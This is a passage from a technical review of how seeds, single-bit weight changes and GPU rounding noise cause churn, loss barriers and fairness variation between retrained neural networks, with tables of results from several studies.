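For correlations there is an older method, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Chang and colleagues use it to compare language models on a large set of prompts. They collected 20 responses per prompt from each model and computed, for every prompt, the share of responses of a certain kind. Each share is the model's true rate plus sampling noise. If the noise in the two models is independent, it adds to the spread of each model's shares without adding to what they have in common, and so it lowers the correlation. Spearman's correction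 is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where $r$ is the observed correlation and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' measurements. Reliability is the fraction of the spread that reflects real differences between prompts.

To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues split its responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and correlated the two sets of shares. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, which makes it noisier than the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation between halves, $r_{\text{half}}$, into the reliability of all 20:

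$$\rho = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}.$$

If the halves correlate at 0.80 for both models, each model's reliability is 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.80 between the models then gives 0.80/0.89 ≈ 0.90. Because reliability is an estimate, the corrected figure can slightly exceed 1 when two models are nearly identical.

The correction removes only noise that differs between the two halves. If an auditor runs each model on a different type of GPU, any consistent effect of the hardware appears in both halves, so the correction leaves it in and it looks like a difference between the models.

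## Experiments that perturb the starting weights

Researchers test whether differences as small as rounding errors can account for the churn between two training runs. They remove every other difference between the runs, make one tiny change by hand, and train both to the end.

### One source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen developed the basic protocol in 2021. They gave each source of randomness its own seed. To test one source, they varied its seed over 100 training runs, kept the other seeds fixed, and compared the resulting models. cuDNN's rounding has no seed, so they turned deterministic mode off to test it and left it on for every other test.

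They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave an accuracy of about 90%.

| What differed between runs | Churn | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 0.23 points |
| Order of the data | 10.6% | 0.25 points |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 0.23 points |
| cuDNN rounding only | 10.5% | 0.22 points |
| All of the above | 10.7% | 0.26 points |
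| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% | 0.21 points |

The cuDNN runs differed only in numerical noise, yet they disagreed almost as often as runs that started from completely different weights. Combining all the sources of variation produced hardly more churn than any one alone, which suggests that each source does not add its own separate share.

Finer measures led to the same conclusion. The rank correlation between two models' scores was between 0.871 and 0.873 whichever source varied. Averaging two models' predictions raised accuracy by 1.76 to 1.84 points. Averaging identical models would gain nothing, so the gain reflects how much their mistakes differ. CKA, which compares activations inside the networks, showed small differences between the sources, mainly in the output of the first block of layers.

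### A change of one bit

To explain why such different sources have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that could produce it. They picked a random weight in the first layer and changed it to the next number that 32-bit floating point can represent. For example, this changes a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, a difference of less than a ten-millionth of its value. They then trained the altered and original networks deterministically, with identical settings.

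The two accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56% after one epoch, 33.45% and 31.12% after two, and 41.27% and 30.85% after three. By the end of training, the altered model was at 90.12% and the original at 90.0%, a smaller gap than the roughly 0.3 points by which two such runs typically differ.

Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different random weight each time. On average, two of the trained models made different predictions on 10.6% of the test images.

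They also tried the one-bit change on other models and data:

| Model | Data | Churn, all sources varied | Churn, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| One hidden layer, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.56% | 0.30% |
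| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small recurrent language model | Penn Treebank (English text) | 17.4% | 17.7% |

For the language model, churn is the share of positions where two models predict different next words. The ImageNet figures come from 20 runs each, and the others from 100 each.

The one-bit change altered none of the linear model's predictions. A linear model computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels, and its loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, so training with a suitable learning rate leads to the bottom from any starting point. Summers and Dinneen found that the altered and original models stayed extremely close throughout training. Adding one hidden layer was enough to remove this stability.

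The linear model also shows that noise can cause churn without any such instability. Varying only its initial weights produced churn of 0.5%, compared with 5.5% when everything varied. Most of the 5.5% therefore seems to come from randomness throughout training, such as image order and data augmentation.

On MNIST, the one-bit change produced only about half the churn that new seeds did. The network was 99.14% accurate, which left little room for disagreement in either case. The convolutional network with one hidden layer showed a similar gap at much higher churn. Summers and Dinneen suggest that how unstable training is may depend on how the model and data fit together, including how much the model overfits, but they did not test this.

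### From one bit to any noise

Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source of noise that changes the weights at all will cause at least as much variation as the one-bit change. On this account, cuDNN's rounding causes as much churn as a new seed because it alters the weights early in training and the instability of training then amplifies the change.

The argument gives only a minimum. Experiments have to determine whether that minimum comes close to the churn from new seeds, and on MNIST it did not. If a discrepancy in the gradient is too small to change the last digit of any stored weight, rounding removes it and the two runs stay identical.

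With longer training, a tiny perturbation causes nearly as much disagreement as a new seed. Jordan repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one random weight by 1.001, which is still tiny but much larger than a single-bit change. In short training runs, the altered and original networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, disagreement was 5.14% for the altered weight and 5.19% for different seeds. Jordan saw a similar effect after changing only the numerical precision of the first training step, for example from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, so those runs differed only by numerical noise in one step.

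The variation in accuracy followed the same pattern over 4,000 runs per setting. After four epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when initial weights, data order and augmentation all varied. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. Varying a single source produced as much variation as varying all three only in runs of about 32 epochs or more. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit runs on CIFAR-10 lasted at least 200 epochs, so they could not have shown this dependence on training length.

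Other studies disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the initial weights reduced churn while fixing the data order had no effect, but Jordan cites another study in which data order mattered more. Differences in training length may explain some of this disagreement, although nobody has shown this.

The evidence on larger generative models is also mixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights. Varying only the initial weights produced 93% of the standard deviation in final loss that came from varying both the initial weights and the data order, and varying only the data order produced 88%. With five runs per setting, the estimates are too rough to distinguish either figure from 100%. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports lower percentages for an image generator scored on how closely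 its pictures resemble real ones. Varying only the initial weights produced about 67% of the full spread between seeds, and varying only the random noise used in training produced about 77%.

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) continued training a partly trained language model of about 1.5 billion weights for 1,000 steps. A single tiny change to the model or the optimiser's memory changed the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at no more than 1.9% of positions, while using different training data over the same steps changed it at 8.7%. So for large models over short training periods, a tiny change may cause much less churn than a new data order, which is consistent with Jordan's results for short runs.

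### Noise that starts later

Summers and Dinneen tested whether the variation between runs arises in the first moments of training, when the weights are still random. They trained their ResNet deterministically for some number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary until the end. The final accuracies varied nearly as much when the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it was present from the start, and the variation fell only gradually with later starts.

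Kwok and colleagues came to a different view of the early phase by using a single change instead of continuing noise. They trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies, and changed the weights of one. Both copies then trained to the end with the same data order and augmentation, using deterministic arithmetic. They confirmed that two unchanged copies ended up identical.

Most of their experiments used a 20-layer ResNet that reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They changed the weights either along the gradient from a random batch, much like one extra training step, or by adding random noise. The changes ranged from 10% down to 0.01% of the size of the network's weights at the start of training. To go lower, they applied the 0.01% change to only a fraction of the weights, and finally to a single weight. That smallest change was well below the noise that hardware introduces.

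### The loss barrier

Instead of counting disagreements, Kwok and colleagues mainly measured the loss barrier, which describes what lies between two trained networks. Suppose the networks have final weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Any weighted average of the two lists is also a set of weights, and therefore a network with its own loss $L$. The barrier is the most by which the loss of an averaged network exceeds the corresponding average of the two original losses:

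$$B(w_1, w_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha w_1 + (1-\alpha)w_2\big) - \alpha L(w_1) - (1-\alpha)L(w_2)\Big].$$

Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier using the training loss at 11 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, a term Frankle and colleagues coined in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). If we picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, connected networks lie in the same valley, or basin, and a barrier is a ridge between two basins.

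A low barrier does not guarantee low churn. The earlier toy models A and B disagree on 20% of their inputs, yet the barrier between them is zero because both are linear classifiers and the usual classification loss is convex in their weights.

A high barrier does not guarantee churn either. In the earlier example of swapped hidden units, the networks with weights $(1, -1, 2, -3)$ and $(-1, 1, -3, 2)$ give the same output for every input, so churn between them is zero. Averaging their weights gives $(0, 0, -0.5, -0.5)$, and this network always outputs zero. On the inputs 1 and −1, the original networks output 2 and −3. If those are the correct answers, both originals have a squared error of 0, but the averaged network has a mean squared error of $(4 + 9)/2 = 6.5$, so the barrier is 6.5.

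For the ResNet, changing the initial weights by 0.01% led to large barriers at the end of training, and even changing a single weight caused one. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only the largest changes, at 10% of the initial weights' size, still produced a barrier. The direction of the change mattered little at the start, but later in training, random noise had less effect than a step along a gradient.

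Summers and Dinneen found that noise can start after 50 epochs and still cause almost full variation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kwok and colleagues' result, because Summers and Dinneen's noise continued until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread of accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues measured barriers. Jordan measured churn itself and found an effect in the same direction as Kwok and colleagues did, with the finished networks disagreeing less the later a single weight was changed.

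Numerical noise occurs at every step of a real training run, so in this respect it more closely resembles Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Frankle and colleagues had also used continuing noise, by training two copies of a network on different batches from a chosen point onwards. According to *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), they found that on standard image datasets the two copies reached the same basin if they separated after an early period of training. Kwok and colleagues compared a single change with continuing noise and found that the barriers from the single change were a lower bound on those from continuing noise.

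A barrier could arise merely because one copy's hidden units ended up in a different order, as in the swapped-unit example. To test this, Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not shrink. The same method does reduce barriers between networks with different initial weights, so they argue that their networks had learned different functions, although a better reordering could still exist. The activations in the last block of layers also differed more when barriers were higher. Together with the churn that Summers and Dinneen measured directly, these results make it unlikely that the networks differ only in the order of their hidden units.

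Using a wider network with fewer layers lowered the barriers, as did a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises. Combining the two lowered the barriers further but didn't eliminate them for changes made at the start of training. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable. The paper contradicts itself on batch size, as its main text reports that larger batches improved stability but its appendix reports that they raised the barriers.

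Kwok and colleagues found that neither weight distance nor barriers grew exponentially during training. The nickname "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, and a simple linear model of chaos would predict exponential growth.

### Pretrained models

Developers often start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a new task. All the copies then begin from weights that already work. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They changed one copy's weights at the very start of fine-tuning:

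| Size of the change | Final weight distance | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

The barriers were zero to two decimal places, whereas the same kind of network trained from random weights had large barriers. Fine-tuning in the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, was slightly less stable, with barriers of up to 0.01 for changes of this size. Models taken from early in pretraining behaved more like networks trained from scratch.

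Longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the model with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo-1B, an open language model of about one billion weights, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They speculate that a heavily pretrained model overfits its original data and becomes brittle. Among four vision transformers, too, the one with an extra round of training before fine-tuning had the largest barriers, about ten times those of the same-sized model without that extra round.

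Barriers between fine-tuned language models can correspond to differences in behaviour. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks and found that the models formed clusters, with barriers between clusters but not within them. They used specially designed test sets to show that models in different clusters relied on different strategies to classify text.

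### When weight distance and behaviour disagree

Kwok and colleagues found that, for ResNets trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, weight distance and the barrier rose together consistently across training settings. The relationship was much weaker for the vision transformer, and for BERT it was weak or absent on several tasks.

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 is a counterexample. Making the initial change a thousand times larger increased the final weight distance by only about 2.5%, and the barrier stayed at zero throughout. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a distance of 39 about how large the initial change was or whether the two networks lie in different basins.

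Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, found a similar gap in language models trained from scratch. They deterministically trained pairs of small GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each. The two models in a pair were identical for the first 199 of 9,536 steps. At step 200, one received a different text in a single row of its 256-row batch, and after that both saw the same data again. The experiment changed the data instead of the weights, but in effect it gave one model a single slightly different update.

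| Comparison | Weight distance | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed, one row changed | 235 | 0.15 |
| Different seeds | 533 | 4.93 |

Changing one row moved the final weights 44% as far apart as changing the seed did, but the barrier was only 3% as high. Both percentages need some caution, because differently arranged hidden units inflate the distance between models with different seeds, and the barrier between those models may be close to the highest that this kind of loss normally reaches. Weight distance has no such ceiling. Speck and Shepard did not measure churn, so models with a barrier of 0.15 could still disagree on many individual words.

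Training runs can produce similar predictions even when their weights are almost unrelated. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), small sets of added weights trained from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, where 0 means unrelated directions, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

Liu and colleagues trained a language model of about 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and directly measured how changing the weights at different points in training affected its predictions. When they made a change of nominal size $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 and trained for 1,000 more steps, the most probable next token differed at about 27% of positions. The same change at step 4,000 affected only 1% to 1.5%. In both cases the average loss differed by at most 0.06. In another test of the step-2,000 model, 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physics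 changed, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that a model stops being sensitive to small changes soon after training starts, because this model was still sensitive at step 2,000, 40% of the way through training. The sensitive point came at different steps with other seeds. It may mainly reflect the learning rate, which was a better predictor of how far the runs separated than the researchers' measure of sensitivity.

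In these small models, runs whose weights were further apart also behaved more differently. After 1,000 steps, the distance relative to the size of the weights was about 0.4 for the sensitive runs and less than 0.015 for the stable ones. The pattern reversed in some of Liu and colleagues' tests on the 1.5-billion-weight model with a different optimiser. As the relative weight distance fell from 0.00022 to 0.00004, the share of generated texts that matched exactly also fell, from 59.4% to 39.6%.

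The state of a training run includes the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to compute the next update. When Liu and colleagues changed these averages but left the weights alone, after 200 steps the runs had separated about as much as when they changed the weights.

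## Image classifiers and other small models retrained under hardware noise alone

In the perturbation experiments, researchers imitate numerical noise by making a small change by hand, usually once. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups instead studied the noise that real hardware produces. They fixed every seed, trained the same model repeatedly, and compared the results. Nearly all of their models were image classifiers, and all were small by today's standards.

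### Four conditions

Zhuang and colleagues trained each network under four conditions:

- **Both noises:** the seeds vary and the software runs with its default settings.
- **Seed noise only:** the seeds vary, but deterministic settings remove the numerical noise.
- **Numerical noise only:** the seed stays fixed and the software runs with its default settings.
- **Neither:** the seed stays fixed and the software runs deterministically, as a control.

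They trained a small three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each got ten runs per condition on each of three NVIDIA GPUs (P100, V100 and RTX5000). ResNet-50 on ImageNet costs more to train, so it got five runs per condition, all on the V100. The V100 results show how little accuracy depended on the kind of noise:

| Network and data | Both noises | Seed noise only | Numerical noise only |
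|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 62.03% ± 0.91 | 62.35% ± 0.61 | 61.69% ± 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.32% ± 0.17 | 93.44% ± 0.05 | 93.41% ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73.42% ± 0.25 | 73.35% ± 0.14 | 73.41% ± 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.58% ± 0.10 | 76.61% ± 0.10 | 76.60% ± 0.05 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs, in percentage points. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the smaller differences between columns mean little. Accuracy was stable, but either kind of noise produced churn of nearly 15% on ImageNet.

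The small network is an exception. At 62% accuracy on 10,000 test images, independent errors can produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.49 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.91 points, so some of those runs were probably better than others in general. With numerical noise alone, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.31 points on all three GPUs.

Hardware noise and seed noise had more similar effects on ImageNet than in most of the other experiments, where seed noise usually caused more churn and larger weight distances. Summers and Dinneen's cuDNN runs, by contrast, nearly matched their runs with new seeds. For both ResNets, combining the two kinds of noise caused about as much churn as either alone, or slightly more.

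Zhuang and colleagues' charts show scaled weight distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, out of a maximum of 2, for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with GPUs. The researchers treat this distance as a sign of how much the learned functions differ, and consider it extremely unlikely that two runs would end up with the same function but differently ordered hidden units. But weight distance can also mislead in other ways, as Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned networks showed.

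### Hardware and network design

Numerical noise caused the most churn on the V100, which has 5,120 general-purpose cores, compared with 3,584 on the P100 and 3,072 on the RTX5000. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that more parallel work means more noise, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only three chips, which also differ in other ways.

The RTX5000 also has Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication that resemble those in a TPU. Churn stayed high when training used them, apparently because the GPU still does other operations on its ordinary cores. On a TPU, fixing the seed removed all variation in accuracy. When the seeds varied, TPU runs had less churn than GPU runs but a similar spread in accuracy.

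Adding batch normalisation to the small network, the only one that lacked it, cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 points. Batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using the average and spread of each batch. Independent errors alone could produce a spread of 0.30, so batch normalisation may have removed most of the real differences in quality between runs.

These experiments compared runs on the same type of chip, but an auditor may have different hardware from the developer. Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, repeated three experiments five times each in every combination of 13 hardware and four software environments. Changing the environment alone made accuracy on the same deterministic examples vary by more than 6%. That figure is the difference between the highest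 and lowest of many runs, so it isn't comparable with the standard deviations above. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also reports that results changed with the GPU model and the PyTorch version, though it does not measure the GPU effect.

### How far accuracy moves with a fixed seed

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained six networks with 11 combinations of TensorFlow and NVIDIA libraries, all on the same type of GPU. They measured the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs. The table gives the largest gap they found for each network.

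| Network | Data | Gap with seeds free | Gap with seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST | 10.8 points | 0.1 points |
| LeNet4 | MNIST | 10.6 points | 0.5 points |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 90.4 points | 1.2 points |
| ResNet38 | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

Fixing the seeds made no statistically detectable difference to the spread for the three larger networks. It greatly reduced the spread for the LeNets, because some random initial weights led to very poor models. In four of the 16 LeNet5 runs with free seeds, training barely got started and accuracy stayed below 20%, a failure that numerical noise never caused.

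Pham and colleagues observe that larger networks generally varied more under numerical noise. But the smaller networks were also trained on the easiest dataset, where accuracy was close to 99% and had little room to vary.

The 2.9-point gap for WideResNet is more than three times the 0.8-point improvement that another research group had reported over the same network, but much of it reflects the small test set. Pham and colleagues tested on just 2,500 images, so the gap amounts to about 72 of them. With accuracy near 79%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points, and the observed figure was 0.7, so the gap is compatible with 16 equally good models.

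This variation can still mislead a researcher who trains each model once. Over 16 fixed-seed runs, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so a researcher comparing one run of each could have ranked ResNet38 higher. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of the 901 researchers and practitioners who responded did not know or were unsure that such variation exists.

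Two details of the method may have added to the variation. Parallel data loading, which Pham and colleagues count as a source of implementation noise, can change the order of the training examples even with a fixed seed. They also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, so they may have compared models from different points in training.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in two sets of 50 runs. One set used the same seed throughout, so its runs differed only in GPU noise, and the other used different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with the same seed and 0.027 with different seeds. From the ratio of 74%, they conclude that GPU noise dominates the other sources. But the ratio of the variances is about 55%, and even that isn't really GPU noise's share of the total, because the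 effects of the two kinds of noise aren't additive.

Their absolute figures are also odd. A standard deviation of 0.020 is 2 percentage points, roughly nine times what Summers and Dinneen measured with cuDNN noise and four times the most that independent errors could produce on 10,000 test images. Either training was unusually unstable or the table contains a mistake. The accuracy and loss columns may be swapped. If so, the figures listed for loss would be standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.35 percentage points in accuracy, much closer to other studies, and the ratio of variances would be 76%.

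### A thousand different sets of weights

Shanmugavelu and colleagues studied a graph neural network, which makes predictions about connected items by combining information from their neighbours. The network had two layers and sorted 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using their content and the citations between them. The researchers left only one nondeterministic operation in the program, which adds up values from neighbouring papers. They trained the network 1,000 times, for ten epochs each time.

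All runs reached similar losses, but no two produced the same weights. The models' outputs were nearly the same, so Shanmugavelu and colleagues' description of the models as "completely non-reproducible" applies only to the stored bits. When the team ran the finished models deterministically, the outputs differed by about four parts in a million on average, and only 16% of the individual output values differed at all. Differences this small could change a label only if the top two classes were almost exactly tied.

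Running a single trained model with the nondeterministic operation switched on changed its outputs by 2.6 parts in a million, more than half as much as retraining did. In this experiment, numerical noise made every set of weights unique without noticeably changing the models' behaviour. Ten epochs may have been too few for the differences to grow. An exact comparison would find different weights in all 1,000 of these reruns, as it would in the ImageNet runs that disagree on one image in seven.

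### Classes and groups

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that noise affects some parts of the data disproportionately. For ResNet-18, they found that the standard deviation of accuracy on the most variable class was four times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. For the small network, the ratios were three and 23.

However, a class has far fewer test images than the whole dataset, so its accuracy should vary more. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so accuracy on a typical class should vary $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as much as total accuracy. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ratio is 10.

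Reporting the most variable class raises the ratio further, because estimates from ten runs are noisy. Even if all classes were equally variable, the largest of the ten class estimates for CIFAR-10 would typically be about a third too high, and the largest of the 100 for CIFAR-100 about 60% too high. The expected ratios are therefore about 4.2 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for CIFAR-100.

Small samples can therefore explain the whole effect on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100. A class with twice the usual variation per image would bring the CIFAR-100 ratio to about 23. Some runs might also be better at recognising a class in general, so that errors on its images rise and fall together. The published ratios aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

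Pham and colleagues found a more extreme case in their fixed-seed WideResNet runs, where accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a gap of 52.4 points. The test set contained 21 camels, so the worst model recognised eight and the best 19. Pham and colleagues argue that a lack of images doesn't explain the gap, because other classes were about the same size. But accuracy is imprecise for every class that small, and they reported the largest gap across all classes.

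Even so, chance on 21 images may not explain the whole gap. Suppose each model had an independent 50% chance of classifying each camel image correctly, the value that gives the most variation. Accuracy would have a standard deviation of 10.9 points, and the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs would average about 39 points. For the class with the largest gap, Pham and colleagues report a standard deviation of 16.3 points. Either the search through many classes and software versions turned up a set of runs that varied unusually widely by chance, or some models really were better at recognising camels.

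Zhuang and colleagues also compared men with women and young people with old, using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained ResNet-18 ten times per condition to detect a yes-or-no attribute. The most striking result was for the false negative rate, the share of people with the attribute that the model misses. With numerical noise alone, its standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.61 points for men and 0.45 points for everyone combined.

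Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed men with the attribute. If the test set has the same proportions, it contains about 170 such men. The group sizes are enough to predict how much more variable each group's rate should be than the overall rate:

| Group | Training images with the attribute | Ratio predicted from size | Both noises | Seed noise only | Numerical noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
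| Men | 1,387 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Women | 22,880 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Young | 20,230 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Old | 4,037 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The predicted ratio for men falls within the observed range, and the false negative rate for old people varied less than expected from the size of the group. The results for accuracy are less consistent. Accuracy for old people varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy with both kinds of noise and 2.4 times as much with numerical noise alone, compared with a predicted ratio of 2.1.

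Zhuang and colleagues attribute the extra variation to how rarely these groups appear in the training data. That may be part of the cause, since retrained models may disagree on more cases when they have few examples to learn from. But groups that are rare in the training data are also rare in the test set, and small test groups alone would produce ratios like these.

### Fairness with a fixed seed

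Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, provide the best evidence that some differences between groups are more than small-sample noise. They trained image classifiers with 22 bias-reduction methods and five ordinary baselines, running each 16 times with the same seed, data order and initial weights.

One of their measures is demographic parity, the gap between two groups in how often the model answers "yes". For a method that adds a fairness penalty to the loss, the gap between men and women on CelebA ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points across the 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

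CelebA has 19,962 test images. If 42% of them show men, as in the training set, deciding each image by an independent coin toss would give this gap a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 points. The observed standard deviation is four times larger, so the runs must differ in how they treat men and women in general, and testing on more photographs would not make the variation disappear.

This was the largest difference Qian and colleagues found. Other models varied much less; for an ordinary classifier trained on photographs of everyday scenes, the same measure varied by less than 0.1 points. Methods for reducing bias lowered the average bias relative to the baseline in 103 comparisons, but in 36 of those they also increased the variation between runs.

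Comparing single runs can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a method works. One method raised a bias score from 7.4% to 8.7% on average, but comparing its best run (6.1%) with one baseline run (7.8%) would suggest that it reduced bias.

The variation can also change the result of a compliance test. Qian and colleagues used a measure of unequal treatment for which a US legal case had set a limit of 20%. One model scored 17.9% and passed, but a rerun with the same seed scored 20.4% and failed. They suggest developers could train several times and keep the fairest model, but recommend further testing because a model that looks fair on test data may not be fair in use.

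### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan argues that repeated runs of standard training hardly differ in true accuracy, so retraining to get a better score is mostly pointless. Zhuang and colleagues argue that the noise matters because it affects subgroups and individual predictions, and they call deterministic tools critical for AI safety. Their findings are mostly compatible, because Jordan measured the average over all inputs and Zhuang and colleagues looked at parts of the data.

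Accuracy on a small group can change a lot with little effect on that average. Men with the attribute make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images. If one model's error rate on them were ten percentage points higher than another's, this would lower its overall accuracy by less than 0.09 points. Changes in accuracy on larger groups can also cancel out. A run that tends to label ambiguous cat-or-dog pictures "cat" gets more cats right and more dogs wrong, so its overall accuracy barely changes.

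A group's true accuracy could vary between runs even though Jordan found that errors on different images are nearly independent. It would be the same in every run if the errors were fully independent, but his check of individual pairs only looked for departures from independence of more than two percentage points. Much smaller departures are enough if they all point the same way. If the chance of getting both images wrong were 0.25 points higher than independence predicts, for every pair of images in a class, the true accuracy on that class would vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$, or five points. Jordan's results don't show that such variation exists.

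Jordan tested whether the runs that did best on half the images also did better on the other half. Applying this test to each group could settle the question, but Zhuang and colleagues, Pham and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues did not report such a test.

Jordan's evidence is also incomplete, because his main experiments varied the seeds rather than hardware noise alone. He also found exceptions in which true accuracy did vary, namely short training runs, unstable fine-tuning and shifted test data. Qian and colleagues' fairness penalty may be another case of unstable training.

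No one appears to have repeated the fixed-seed experiments on image classifiers at scale in 2025 or 2026. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained image classifiers and time-series forecasting models 18,600 times, but varied only the seeds. They assumed that other sources of noise have similar effects, based on earlier work by Summers and Dinneen and by Zhuang and colleagues, among others. Their forecasting models had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as their image classifiers, so Jordan's reassuring results may not extend to other kinds of model. The newest evidence on numerical noise alone comes from language models, where Chang and colleagues found that the losses of two runs with the same seed diverged at the third training step.

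For individuals, the dispute is partly about values. Numerical noise changes the prediction on about one ImageNet image in seven, and stable averages don't help a person whose application depends on a similar change. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue that legal analysis should consider the range of outcomes that retraining could give a person, as well as the decision one model made. In their example, a lender's training process gives two applicants overlapping ranges of credit scores, so some models can tell the applicants apart and others cannot.

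They also warn that numerical noise, unlike seed noise, does not come from a known probability distribution. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found some support for this when they measured rounding differences in sums that used only atomic additions. The differences did not follow a normal distribution, and the researchers couldn't explain the shape because NVIDIA does not publish how its GPUs schedule work.

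The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work Cooper and colleagues discuss, take an opposing view. They argue that arbitrary decisions cause harm when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of many opportunities, not simply because they are arbitrary. By that standard, rounding noise would do little harm if every lender trained its own model, since one model might accept an applicant whom another rejects by chance. It would do much more harm if all lenders used the same model.

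## Language models and image generators trained again from the same seed

An image classifier's labels are either right or wrong, but two equally capable generative models can also differ in behavior that accuracy doesn't measure, such as which requests they refuse or whether they admit a mistake. In 2026, three research groups retrained generative models with every seed fixed and got conflicting results on how much numerical noise matters.

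### A language model pretrained twice more

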